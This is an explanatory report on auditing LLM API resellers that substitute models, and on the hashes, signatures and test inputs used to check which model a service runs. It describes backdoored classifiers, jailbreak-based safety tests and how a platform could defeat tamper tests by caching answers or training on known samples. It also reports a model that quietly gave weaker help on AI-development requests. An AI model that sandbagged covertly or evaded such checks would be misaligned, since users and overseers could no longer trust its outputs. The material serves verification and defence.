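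To find these services, the researchers searched the published code of papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one undocumented reseller. The researchers then searched GitHub for the resellers' web addresses, and repeated this until they found no new services. In total they found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Fifteen of the services had operators whose identity was not transparent, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up the results.

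The researchers examined three popular services in depth, calling them A, E and H. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models from each, or 24 products in all. A tool named LLMmap, which identifies models from their answers to prepared questions, found the wrong model in 11 of the 24 (45.83%). In another three, the match was right but unusually weak. These are the 11 mismatches:

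| Model sold | Closest match | Sellers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A and E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | A and E |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A and H |

Not all of these mismatches look like cost-cutting. Six products matched a much smaller model or one without the advertised reasoning ability. Two matched a larger, more expensive model than the one sold (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini). A seller has little reason to make that swap, so the tool may have confused closely related models. The other three matched a different release from the same model family.

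Even a match with a much cheaper model can be misleading. The two products sold as GPT-5 that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. GLM-4-9B is unlikely to have produced those answers alone, since Qwen2.5-7B, a similarly small model, scored just 3.33% on the same problems. The sellers may have been using another model, or several.

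To measure how often their tests were wrong, the researchers built six services, three that ran the advertised model and three that secretly ran another. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest products would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance errors cannot explain 11 alarms. But the three substitutions copied patterns the researchers had seen in the market, and none involved a provider trying to evade detection.

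They also used Model Equality Testing, which compares the pattern of answers from two services without identifying the model. In the six test services, it had a false-alarm rate of 4.67% and missed 18.67% of substitutions. It found a difference between the resellers and the official service in 40 of 66 comparisons. This suggests that many of the resold products were not equivalent to the originals, although a change of settings could also produce a difference.

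#### The right fingerprint with the wrong answers

Gemini-2.5-flash had the largest fall in quality, even though the LLMmap fingerprint test identified it correctly at all three resellers. It answered 83.82% of the US medical licensing questions in the MedQA collection correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each reseller. Its score on a set of legal questions fell by 40 to 43 percentage points.

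One MedQA question is about a patient in active labour with major bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that is not equipped for high-risk pregnancies. In all three runs, Google's service gave the correct answer, which was to treat her and transfer her after a written request. All three resellers gave the same wrong answer every time.

The researchers suggest that the resellers were running the real model with its reasoning step disabled or cut short to save money. They could not confirm this, and they list truncated input and wrong settings among other reasons the right model can give bad answers. Three sellers had nearly identical scores, which seems to point to a shared cause, such as a common supplier or default setting. Whatever the cause, a model that passes an identity test may still be unfit for a clinic to use because of how someone runs it.

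Safety tests were unreliable too. The researchers used known techniques for getting round a model's refusals and had another language model score how harmful the answers were. For Gemini-2.5-flash, one technique produced a score of 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. Someone who tested the model through a reseller would have thought it safer than it was. One reseller's GPT-5-mini scored higher than the official service, 0.04 compared with 0.02, but a difference this small may mean little.

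Buyers could not easily protect themselves by paying more. Service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini-2.0-flash, but the model it served matched a different one. Across the 24 products, the researchers found no significant relationship between price and loss of accuracy, though a sample this small could hide a moderate one.

The audit does not prove that any particular seller committed fraud. The researchers say that a fingerprint match supports a claim about which model is running but cannot prove it, and that their results do not establish intent. They use "deceptive model claim" to mean a mismatch between the advertised model and the evidence. The results do not cover the other 14 services, and any of the three tested could have changed suppliers the next day. The researchers also treat a pass cautiously, because a good enough imitation could pass both tests.

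### Where cheap access comes from

A suspiciously low price can mean that the model is fake, or that it is real but the seller did not pay for it.

Lenhard, writing on the blog of the security vendor Vectoral in June 2026, describes a Chinese market with four layers. Merchants sell virtual payment cards and accounts registered in bulk. *Account pools* combine dozens or hundreds of these accounts behind a single connection. *Relays* sell access to the pools, with billing and customer support. The buyers are developers and small companies, plus some larger customers who want to distil the models. One relay sold $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or roughly $60. The ten cheapest relays in Lenhard's list had typical discounts of 94% to 98%.

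These figures come from a vendor with an interest in the problem, and some of the description relies on anonymous forum posts. An investigation by Google Threat Intelligence Group supports the description of the methods. It found hackers using a tool called Claude-Relay-Service to combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, and subsidising their work by using free trials and rapidly replacing accounts. Google warned that such tools could also support unauthorised resale. But its report is mainly about spies and criminals who want access for themselves, and does not confirm Lenhard's prices or the size of the market.

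Other sellers use stolen accounts. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for AI use he had not authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. Techzine reports that one large operation resold stolen access at 40% to 60% below the retail price, and that the average market price of an AI account doubled in 2026.

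The software itself is often legitimate. Of the 17 services in *Real Money, Fake Models*, 11 ran on open-source tools, mostly One API or its offshoot New API. Lenhard found the same two programs behind almost every relay and noted that many companies use them to manage their own accounts.

This makes the broker even less certain which model it is selling. A relay might sell the real model today through an account opened with a stolen card. When the model's maker closes that account, the pool of accounts supplying the relay switches to another, which might belong to a different product or supplier. Some pools get their access from coding applications, and some relays send requests through poorly protected customer-support chatbots. Hidden instructions in those products could change the answers even if the underlying model is the one advertised. A relay that buys from such a pool could therefore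 pass a test in the morning and fail it in the afternoon without knowing why.

### Switching models in the open

Some providers switch models deliberately and say so. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a language model with strong biology and cybersecurity abilities. Automated classifiers check each request to Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and can block those that look dangerous. A less capable model may then answer instead, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Blocked biology requests currently go to Opus 5, and blocked requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps show users a notice and label the answer with the model's name. Developers who use the API receive a refusal unless they turn switching on.

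Harmless requests sometimes trigger the switch. When Fable 5 came out, an Anthropic executive told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", so some legitimate scientific or security work could also go to the weaker model (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). An outsider who tested Fable 5 with a mix of ordinary and biology questions might correctly detect two models but wrongly conclude that Anthropic was cheating.

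Under one of its original safeguards, Fable 5 could give less effective help with requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic had mentioned this in the model's technical documentation, but after an outcry it apologised and made the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards have to be more robust because users can probe them. A platform can probe a private check in the same way if it can see which answers the clinic rejects.

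OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* states that the company sends suspicious cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to a notice quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI was still planning to notify users whose requests it had rerouted, so even those who had read the policy might not have known which model had answered them.

With disclosed switching, the provider promises only that Fable 5.2 answers every request that Anthropic's classifiers do not block. A client can't check this from outside without knowing how the classifiers would judge each request. The label helps, but the client still has to trust the provider to apply it accurately, and a broker that turns on switching for its own account could remove the label before passing the answer to the clinic.

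### Settings, updates and faults

Companies that host the same open model can get quite different results from it. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, investigated complaints about odd test scores and found that many came from wrong *decoding parameters*, the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its next word. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* also reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and those of other hosts. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case where the old chat templates, which format a conversation before the model reads it, caused problems when Kimi K2 tried to use other software. The fix was to use versions of the model with updated templates. A host with an old template could therefore have the right weights and still serve a model that didn't work properly.

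A provider's own updates can have a similar effect. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium. It told users about the change, but many felt the tool had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed it in April. Later that month it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the tool worse at coding. Staff had tested this instruction for several weeks without noticing a problem, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Neither change altered the model's weights, so checking a hash of the weights would not have detected either one.

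Outright faults can look even more like fraud. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that affected its models in August and September 2025. The first sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

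An outside test could easily have missed this. With a 0.8% chance of misrouting on each request, seven independent requests would all have gone to the right servers about 95% of the time. In practice, a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent back there, so some customers would have seen repeated failures while others running the same test saw none. Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

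A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third arose because two parts of the system calculated with different numbers of bits and sometimes produced different results for which word was most likely, so the best word could be dropped. Fixing this exposed a deeper fault in another part of the software. The same request could work once and fail the next time.

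Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its detailed account of its mistakes makes this claim more believable, but customers could not confirm it. To them, a bug that sends 16% of requests to the wrong server can look much like a provider secretly saving money on those requests.

The same uncertainty made it hard for users to press their complaints in 2026. Anthropic began investigating reports about Claude Code in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback or reproduce the problems internally. It confirmed three causes in late April. By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Many of them were right that something was wrong, but they had no evidence that Anthropic had to accept. Anthropic said that the API had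 not been affected, but could offer API customers no proof beyond its own account.

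## What can hashes, signatures and secret test inputs show?

Anthropic's customers had to rely on the company's account of what had gone wrong with its models. Someone who has a copy of a model's files can use hashes and signatures to check them without trusting whoever delivered them.

### How a developer signs a model

A model usually consists of several files. The classifier's weights might fill three or four files, and others hold its settings and the code that prepares each scan. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine validly signed files from different versions.

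OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, has a standard format that avoids this problem. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a *manifest* that lists all the files with their hashes, and a single digital signature that covers the whole manifest.

Developers can sign with a key they already have, but then they must keep it safe for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, removes that burden. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends roughly these steps:

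1. The developer's software hashes every file and writes the manifest.
2. The developer logs in through an identity provider, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new public key to that identity for about ten minutes.
3. The software signs the manifest with the matching private key, then throws the key away.
4. It sends the signature and certificate to a public log called Rekor, which returns proof that it has recorded them.
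5. The developer publishes the manifest, signature, certificate and proof alongside the model.

Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes, check the signature, and confirm that the developer signed while the certificate was valid. Red Hat tried this with a small IBM language model. Deleting one settings file from the signed copy made verification fail.

Anyone checking a signature must also know who should have signed the model, since an attacker can alter it and sign it under their own name. IBM's *Signature verification* therefore gives users of its Granite models the IBM email address that the certificate must contain.

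### What a public log adds

If a thief steals the developer's login and signs a backdoored classifier, the signature will be valid. The developer may never find out unless there is a log of signatures whose entries nobody can secretly remove or change.

Rekor relies on a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. Suppose the log has four entries, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs:

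$$h_{ab}=H(h_a,h_b),\qquad h_{cd}=H(h_c,h_d),\qquad \text{root}=H(h_{ab},h_{cd})$$

The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that $c$ is in the log, it supplies $h_d$ and $h_{ab}$. The clinic hashes $c$, combines the result with $h_d$ to get $h_{cd}$, combines that with $h_{ab}$, and compares the outcome with the published root. Any change to $c$ would change the root. The proof stays short as the log grows. For a million entries, it needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

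A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to the clinic and the other to the developer. Outside observers called witnesses guard against this by checking that everyone sees the same growing log. Sigstore had not yet built witnessing into the second version of Rekor when *Rekor v2 GA* announced it.

A log also doesn't keep bad entries out. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) stresses that a log loses most of its benefit if nobody watches it for unexpected entries. The developer in the example would learn of the theft only by monitoring the log for its own name.

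### Who signs models, and what a signature leaves out

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM followed in October 2025 with Granite 4.0, which it called the first cryptographically signed model family of its kind (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*). IBM still labels model signing experimental in its own instructions. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says Google's Kaggle model hub has also integrated the signing format, but HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, says only that Kaggle is adopting it.

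A digital signature is a public check only if the public can get the key needed to verify it. NVIDIA's customers verify signatures with a certificate from the company's website, and the steps in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* do not involve a public log. Hugging Face, the largest hub for open models, supported signatures on uploads, but *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that it did not reveal its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the website's own statement about whether each signature was valid.

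A valid signature also doesn't show that the contents are harmless. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. The first malicious versions came out of the project's normal release process, so they carried valid signed records of their origin, according to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026). The attackers later used a stolen access token to upload more versions, which had no such records. The difference helped investigators work out what had happened, but checking signatures would not have protected anyone who installed the first versions.

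Some developers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through unsigned templates and configuration files, and notes that signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack. The OMS format allows the entire release to be signed, but the signer decides what goes into the manifest.

The checking software can be wrong too. On December 3, 2026, the software security company Chainguard disclosed a flaw that had let anyone with one stolen login token forge Sigstore signatures indefinitely. The flaw involved Ed25519, a common signature method. An Ed25519 signature consists of two values, $R$ and $S$, and is valid if

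$$S\cdot B = R + h\cdot A$$

where $B$ is a fixed point on a curve, $A$ is the public key and $h$ is a hash that depends on the message. Sigstore accepted a public key that behaves like zero. With that key, $h\cdot A$ is zero whatever the message is, so the message drops out of the equation and one fixed signature fits every file. Because the signature never changed, a timestamp from the certificate's ten valid minutes also worked for files made much later. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* says that Sigstore's maintainers fixed the flaw on November 22, the day they received the report.

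### When the platform runs a rounded copy

Developers usually sign weights at full precision, but many people run *quantized* copies, in which someone has rounded the weights to save memory. Rounding changes nearly every byte, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Whoever did the rounding can sign the new file, but they could also sign a backdoored copy, so their signature shows only who made the file.

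A third party can check the rounding by repeating it and comparing hashes, if it always gives the same bytes. Even honest parties may get different bytes. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and calculates $1.23\times1.23-1.51$. The exact product is 1.5129. Rounding it to 1.51 before subtracting gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0029. Real processors differ in the same way, depending on how the software was compiled, and the difference can change the stored weights.

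Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face. The original weights were available for 148 of them, but none of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization, mainly because the file format has no place to describe the computing environment.

Better records would solve much of this. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the files in four collections from the publishers' descriptions and could not reproduce any of those in a popular 4-bit format. After they supplied the missing details of how the software had been compiled to round and, for some models, which precision the publisher had used for each part, seven of the eight files they were trying to rebuild matched exactly on standard PC processors. A platform that recorded its settings could therefore let the developer confirm a rounded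 version of the licensed classifier by rebuilding it. But a successful rebuild would not mean the file is safe, because an attacker can design full-precision weights that become harmful only when rounded, and honest rounding will reproduce the harmful file exactly.

### From the stored file to the running program

A signature protects users only if the serving software checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) studies KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models in the cloud. In its usual setup, KServe downloads the weights from storage each time it starts a copy of the model and does not verify them, so anyone who breaks into the storage can replace the model.

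Kliukovkin proposed checking the hash or signature at this point. Hashing a 140-gigabyte file during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53%. An old version's signature remains valid, so an attacker can roll the model back to a version with known faults unless the check also specifies which version to expect. Someone with access to the machine could also change the weights after the check.

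The proposal assumes that the machine and its operator are honest. It protects an honest platform from a break-in at its storage provider, but it doesn't protect the clinic from the platform. NVIDIA's instructions have a similar gap. The customer following them finds out which version a program uses, downloads that version separately and verifies the download. The result applies only to the downloaded copy, so the customer has to assume that the program is running an identical one.

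To stop the platform from copying the published hash, the developer can send it a random number and ask for the hash of that number followed by the file. The platform cannot look up the answer, but the developer can compute it from its own copy of the file. A correct answer shows that the platform still has access to the licensed file, but not that it uses the file to answer the clinic. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) makes the same objection to any service that lets customers retrieve their model or its hash.

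The clinic receives no evidence about the running model except its answers. Two methods from 2018 were designed to identify a model from its answers, and both are now mainly of historical interest.

### Watermark keys

Adi and colleagues' watermark identifies a model by prearranged wrong answers that an unrelated model is very unlikely to reproduce by chance. If an owner gives 100 abstract pictures random labels from ten categories, an unrelated model would match about ten of the labels, so a model that matches nearly all of them almost certainly derives from the owner's model.

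The pictures and labels make up the secret marking key, and the verification key contains commitments to them. The owner can publish the commitments and open them in a dispute, but opening them reveals the pictures and labels, and other thieves can then train their copies of the model to stop giving those labels.

The first draft of *PublicCheck*, by Wang and colleagues, lists this method among the existing ways to verify a model's integrity, but the method does this poorly because, like other ownership marks, it is designed to survive changes to the model. A compressed copy of the clinic's classifier would probably pass the check. The developer would also have to train deliberate errors into a medical product.

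### Sensitive samples

He et al. designed their test inputs for the opposite purpose, which is that the answers should change if anyone alters the weights at all. They called these inputs *sensitive samples*, an early example of what the field now calls fingerprint samples. A later version of the work appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019.

An ordinary scan makes a poor test because the classifier is usually sure of its answer. Suppose it gives one scan a 99% probability of being urgent and another 51%, and reports "urgent" for both. The platform then changes the weights slightly, lowering the internal score for each scan by 0.1. With the standard formula for turning a score into a probability, the first scan drops to 98.9% and the second to 48.5%. Only the second scan's label changes to "not urgent", which reveals that the model was altered.

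The developer does not know in advance what the platform will change, so He and colleagues look for inputs that react strongly to changes in general. Let $f_i(W,x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $W$ gives to category $i$ for input $x$. If someone changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta w$, the probability changes by approximately

$$f_i(W+\Delta w,x)-f_i(W,x)\approx\nabla_W f_i(W,x)\cdot\Delta w$$

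The gradient $\nabla_W f_i$ lists how fast the probability changes with each weight. Adding up the squared sizes of the gradients for all the categories gives the input's sensitivity:

$$S(x)=\sum_i\left\lVert\nabla_W f_i(W,x)\right\rVert^2$$

If $\Delta w$ is random, with no preferred direction, the average squared change in the answer is proportional to the sensitivity $S(x)$. An attacker's change is not random, so high sensitivity makes detection likely but does not guarantee it.

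#### Keeping the images natural

Maximising $S(x)$ without restriction could produce an image that looks like static, and a platform would easily recognise it as a test. He and colleagues therefore start from a real image $v_0$ and solve

$$v=\arg\max_x S(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\in[0,255]^m,\quad \lVert x-v_0\rVert\le\epsilon$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values. The first condition keeps each value within the normal range, and the second keeps the new image close to the original. The program repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises $S$ and resets any value that leaves the range to the nearest limit. It stops when the image differs too much from the original, or after 1,000 steps.

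The developer needs the full weights to calculate the gradients, but running the test requires only ordinary access to the service. In their experiments, He and colleagues counted only the last layer's weights, because every attack they knew of changed that layer.

#### Covering more of the network

One sensitive image may still not reveal a changed weight, because many networks contain artificial neurons that output zero for some inputs. If a neuron outputs 0 for that image, multiplying the output by a weight of 2 or 200 gives the same result.

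He et al. generated 100 sensitive images, then chose a few that together activated as many neurons as possible. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so at each step they added the image that activated the most neurons not yet covered. In their illustration, three candidates would activate four, eight and three new neurons, so they would add the one that activates eight.

For a face-recognition model, ten images chosen this way activated 3,296 of the 4,096 neurons considered. Someone could change the weights leading out of the other 800 neurons to any values without affecting any of the ten answers.

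#### What the experiments found

He and colleagues altered several image classifiers and counted a detection when at least one test image received a different label. These are the detection rates when the service returned only its top label:

| Alteration | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face-recognition model | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic-sign model that misreads "Stop" as any other sign | 87.68% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
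| Traffic-sign model that misreads "Stop" as "Speed limit 100" | 97.90% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| Object classifier compressed from 32-bit to 8-bit weights | 50.29% | 84.68% | 95.23% | 99.14% |

Ordinary images did much worse. Two of them detected the first of the traffic-sign attacks only 10.6% of the time.

Compression was the hardest change to detect, although it lowered the model's accuracy from 87.6% to 84.1%. The choice of images clearly helped. At least one of the two chosen images exposed the compression almost 85% of the time, compared with about 75% if each had an independent 50.29% chance of exposing it.

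Detection improved further when the service gave more detailed answers. When it returned its top three labels in order, a single image was enough to detect all four alterations every time.

These rates are averages over 10,000 repetitions with different images, but He and colleagues describe only one altered model for each kind of attack. The rates therefore show that the choice of images hardly matters once there are several, but they give little idea of how results would vary between attackers. None of the attackers knew about the test or tried to evade it.

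The method also produced no false alarms, which He and colleagues attribute to their models always giving the same output for the same input. Services that spread requests over different hardware may not be as consistent. If an image is chosen because tiny changes in the weights alter the model's output for it, tiny differences in rounding may alter that output too, so an honest platform could fail the test. A legitimate update to the model will also fail, and the developer then has to make new images.

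### How a platform passes a known test

If the platform learns which ten scans the developer uses, it can return stored answers for them or send only those scans to the licensed classifier. The test then passes every time because the altered model never processes those scans, however sensitive they are to changes in the model.

The platform may not need to know which scans are tests. It could run the licensed classifier honestly for a month, store every scan and answer, and then switch to the compressed copy, returning the stored answer for any scan it has seen before. Reused test scans would still get the correct answer, while real patients' scans, which almost never repeat exactly, would go to the compressed copy. An honest platform that stores answers to avoid repeating work would hide an accidental change in the same way.

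A platform could also use the list to design the alteration. If the classifier has two categories, each test scan fixes only one probability, so ten scans put ten conditions on a model with perhaps millions of weights. Many changes to the weights would therefore keep all ten answers the same. In experiments, Wang and colleagues found that detection fell sharply when an attacker recognised sensitive samples and trained the altered model on them.

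He et al. protected the test by making the images look natural. This helps as long as nobody leaks the list and the developer never uses an image twice. The developer can keep making new images because it has the weights. The clinic can't, so it depends on the developer either to run the test or to send it images that the platform has not seen.

Later researchers have tried to loosen these limits. *PublicCheck* makes its tests by changing natural features of an image instead of adding pixel noise, and requires only the ability to query the model. Language models can give a different answer each time, so work such as *API-TAIL* compares the statistical pattern of many answers instead of checking for exact matches.

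### Files and services, private and public

Private checks can also cover files. *Modelstamp* (2026) describes a tool that can authenticate a model's files with a message authentication code. As with any shared-key check of this kind, anyone who can verify a record can also forge one, and an attacker can reuse an old, valid record. The tool is therefore useful mainly within one company.

The table places each method by what it checks and whether the check still works when the platform knows everything the checker knows:

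| | Private check | Public check |
|---|---|---|
| File | Shared-key authentication, as in *Modelstamp* | Published hashes; signatures, with or without a public log; repeating a fully recorded rounding step; hashing the file with a fresh random number, for anyone who has a copy |
| Service | Sensitive samples; the secret-key version of Adi and colleagues' watermark | No method here shows that a service is running the unaltered model. The public version of the watermark needs the owner's help and shows only where a model came from |

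The public file checks work because the checker can hash their own copy of the file. In a hosted service, the platform controls both the model and the answers, so a public check needs something the platform cannot prepare for or fake. The checker could use tests the platform can't predict, or the platform could supply a cryptographic proof with each answer. Hardware could also sign a statement that links a file's hash to the program that is running.

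## Can clients use test inputs that the platform may also see?

A platform sees every test image as soon as a client sends it. PublicCheck (Wang et al., 2022; presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2023) therefore relies on a trusted server that gives each paying customer a few single-use images.

The images must be easy to make, because the server always needs new ones. They must look like ordinary queries, so that the platform can't single them out. And even a platform with a large collection of old test images must not be able to build an altered model that passes new ones. Wang and colleagues also wanted a method that works without the model's weights, because a company that licenses a model may receive only an encrypted or packaged copy.

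### How PublicCheck makes a test image

A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. PublicCheck looks for images close to a boundary, because changing the model's weights usually moves the boundary a little and may give those images a different label.

PublicCheck changes images using an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, rather than by adjusting individual pixels. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called a latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Changing a number in the code can alter a natural feature, such as the slant of a handwritten digit or the texture of a face.

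For a starting image $x$ and the licensed classifier $f$, the server follows these steps:

1. It encodes the image as $z=En(x)$.
2. It finds the smallest change to the code that gives the rebuilt image a different label: $$\mu=\arg\min_{\Delta z}\lVert\Delta z\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(De(z+\Delta z))\neq f(De(z))$$
3. It draws many random changes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, called the noise scale, and rebuilds an image from each.
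4. It throws away images that look unnatural.
5. It picks one of the remaining images at random and records the licensed classifier's label for it.

The server repeats this with other starting images, and a client rejects the service if even one label differs from the record.

Suppose only one number in a chest scan's code matters. It starts at 0.30, and the classifier's answer changes from "not urgent" to "urgent" at 0.42, so $\mu$ is 0.12. With a noise scale of 0.05, about two-thirds of the new scans have codes between 0.37 and 0.47. If the platform's altered classifier changes its answer at 0.45 instead, it gives a different label to scans between 0.42 and 0.45, which make up about 23% of the new scans. With a noise scale of 0.01, the figure would be about 50%, because the scans lie closer to the boundary.

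The search in the second step usually takes fewer than 100 rounds. In the fourth step, the server compares each candidate with about ten real images from the same category, using a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity. A candidate passes if it is at least as close to each real image as those images are to each other on average. About a quarter of PublicCheck's candidates pass, compared with 1% of sensitive samples.

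### Results on small image classifiers

Wang and colleagues used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in 10 or 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and faces that a classifier sorted by gender (FFHQ). They put backdoors into the classifiers with three known attacks, BadNet, TrojanNN and Clean-Label. They also pruned the classifiers by removing 15% to 24% of the weights and retraining the rest. Pruning changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. The services returned only their top label.

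Randomly chosen ordinary images exposed the backdoored models 10% to 20% of the time. The table gives PublicCheck's detection rates, with a last row for five independent samples that each have a 59% chance of exposing the change:

| Noise scale | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 4 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 95.7% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.05 (default) | 59.0% | 94.9% | 96.8% | 99.4% | 100% |
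| 0.10 | 44.5% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 93.6% | 95.5% |
| 0.50 | 30.3% | 53.4% | 66.4% | 79.8% | 84.3% |
| Independent samples at 59% | 59.0% | 83.2% | 93.1% | 97.2% | 98.8% |

At the default noise scale, two samples detect the change 94.9% of the time, much more often than independent samples could. If one sample misses 41% of the time, two independent samples would both miss 16.8% of the time ($0.41^2$) and so detect the change 83.2% of the time. Averaging over several altered models, some easier to detect than others, can only lower that figure. The second sample catches almost 90% of the changes that the first one misses, and the third catches less than 40% of those still undetected.

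At a noise scale of 0.50, by contrast, the results are close to what independence predicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that each sample tests a different part of the boundary, which could make the samples complementary. But unlike the method for sensitive samples, PublicCheck has no step that chooses complementary images, so the jump at small noise scales remains odd. A clinic would be safer planning with the figures that assume independence. With five samples the difference is small, if each sample has a 59% chance of exposing the change.

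That chance depends on the classifier. One sample exposed a pruned model 57% of the time for CIFAR-10 and more than 90% of the time for CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories give it many more boundaries. Two samples exposed almost all the changes to the face classifier, which has only two possible answers, like the clinic's. When the server made all its test images from a single category, seven samples were enough for 100% detection.

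The largest of these networks, VGG-16, is far smaller than a current language model, and none of the images were medical. To use PublicCheck for chest scans, the server would need an autoencoder trained on similar scans. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on a fifth of the original collection. A hospital might not allow the developer to send that many patients' images to the server, even encrypted. Cutting the autoencoder's data to 5% of the collection hardly affected detection but made the rebuilt images worse until the researchers added a step to improve them.

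### Comparison with sensitive samples

PublicCheck and sensitive samples performed about equally well on backdoored models. On a pruned CIFAR-10 classifier, two PublicCheck images detected the change 98% of the time, compared with 84.4% for two sensitive samples. Five PublicCheck images reached 100%, while ten sensitive samples did not. Wang and colleagues explain that pruning removes weights that have little effect on the model's output, using signals similar to those used to design sensitive samples. Removing those weights therefore changes the model's outputs on sensitive samples only slightly.

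PublicCheck was also faster. For face images, generating 100 sensitive samples and choosing the best ten took 3,690 seconds, or 369 seconds for each image kept. PublicCheck took 9.1 seconds per face image at its default noise scale, about 40 times faster, and 59 seconds on a laptop without a graphics processor. At a noise scale of 0.50 it took about one second per image, but five images at that scale catch only 84.3% of changes.

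In *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, Bai, He and colleagues (2024) timed both methods on the same graphics card and found a smaller gap. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, a sensitive sample took 1.48 seconds and a PublicCheck image took 0.71. For a larger classifier of ordinary photographs, a sensitive sample took 141 seconds and a PublicCheck image took 17.

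Detection also looks weaker in later tests. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on nine combinations of classifier and image collection, altering each classifier in 30 ways. The table shows how often a single image received a different label after each kind of change. The last column uses these rates to calculate an upper limit on the average detection rate for five independently drawn PublicCheck images.

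| Change to the model | Ordinary image | Sensitive sample | PublicCheck image | Five PublicCheck images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight retraining of the last layer | 0.24% | 0.01% | 2.46% | 12% |
| Making one chosen image get a wrong label | 0.86% | 18.88% | 5.61% | 25% |
| Flipping up to five bits in the weights | 2.33% | 0.03% | 25.74% | 77% |
| Pruning | 11.61% | 9.68% | 40.84% | 93% |
| Backdoor | 6.44% | 30.61% | 49.76% | 97% |
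| Rounding the weights to between 8 and 4 bits | 21.09% | 18.76% | 51.72% | 97% |

Averaged over all six kinds of change, a PublicCheck image exposed the alteration 29% of the time and a sensitive sample 13% of the time. This supports the claim that PublicCheck is the better method, at least for pruning and rounding, where sensitive samples did worse than ordinary images. But sensitive samples were more than three times as likely as PublicCheck images to expose an attack on one chosen image. A platform that altered the classifier to misread one patient's scan would pass a five-image PublicCheck test at least three times in four.

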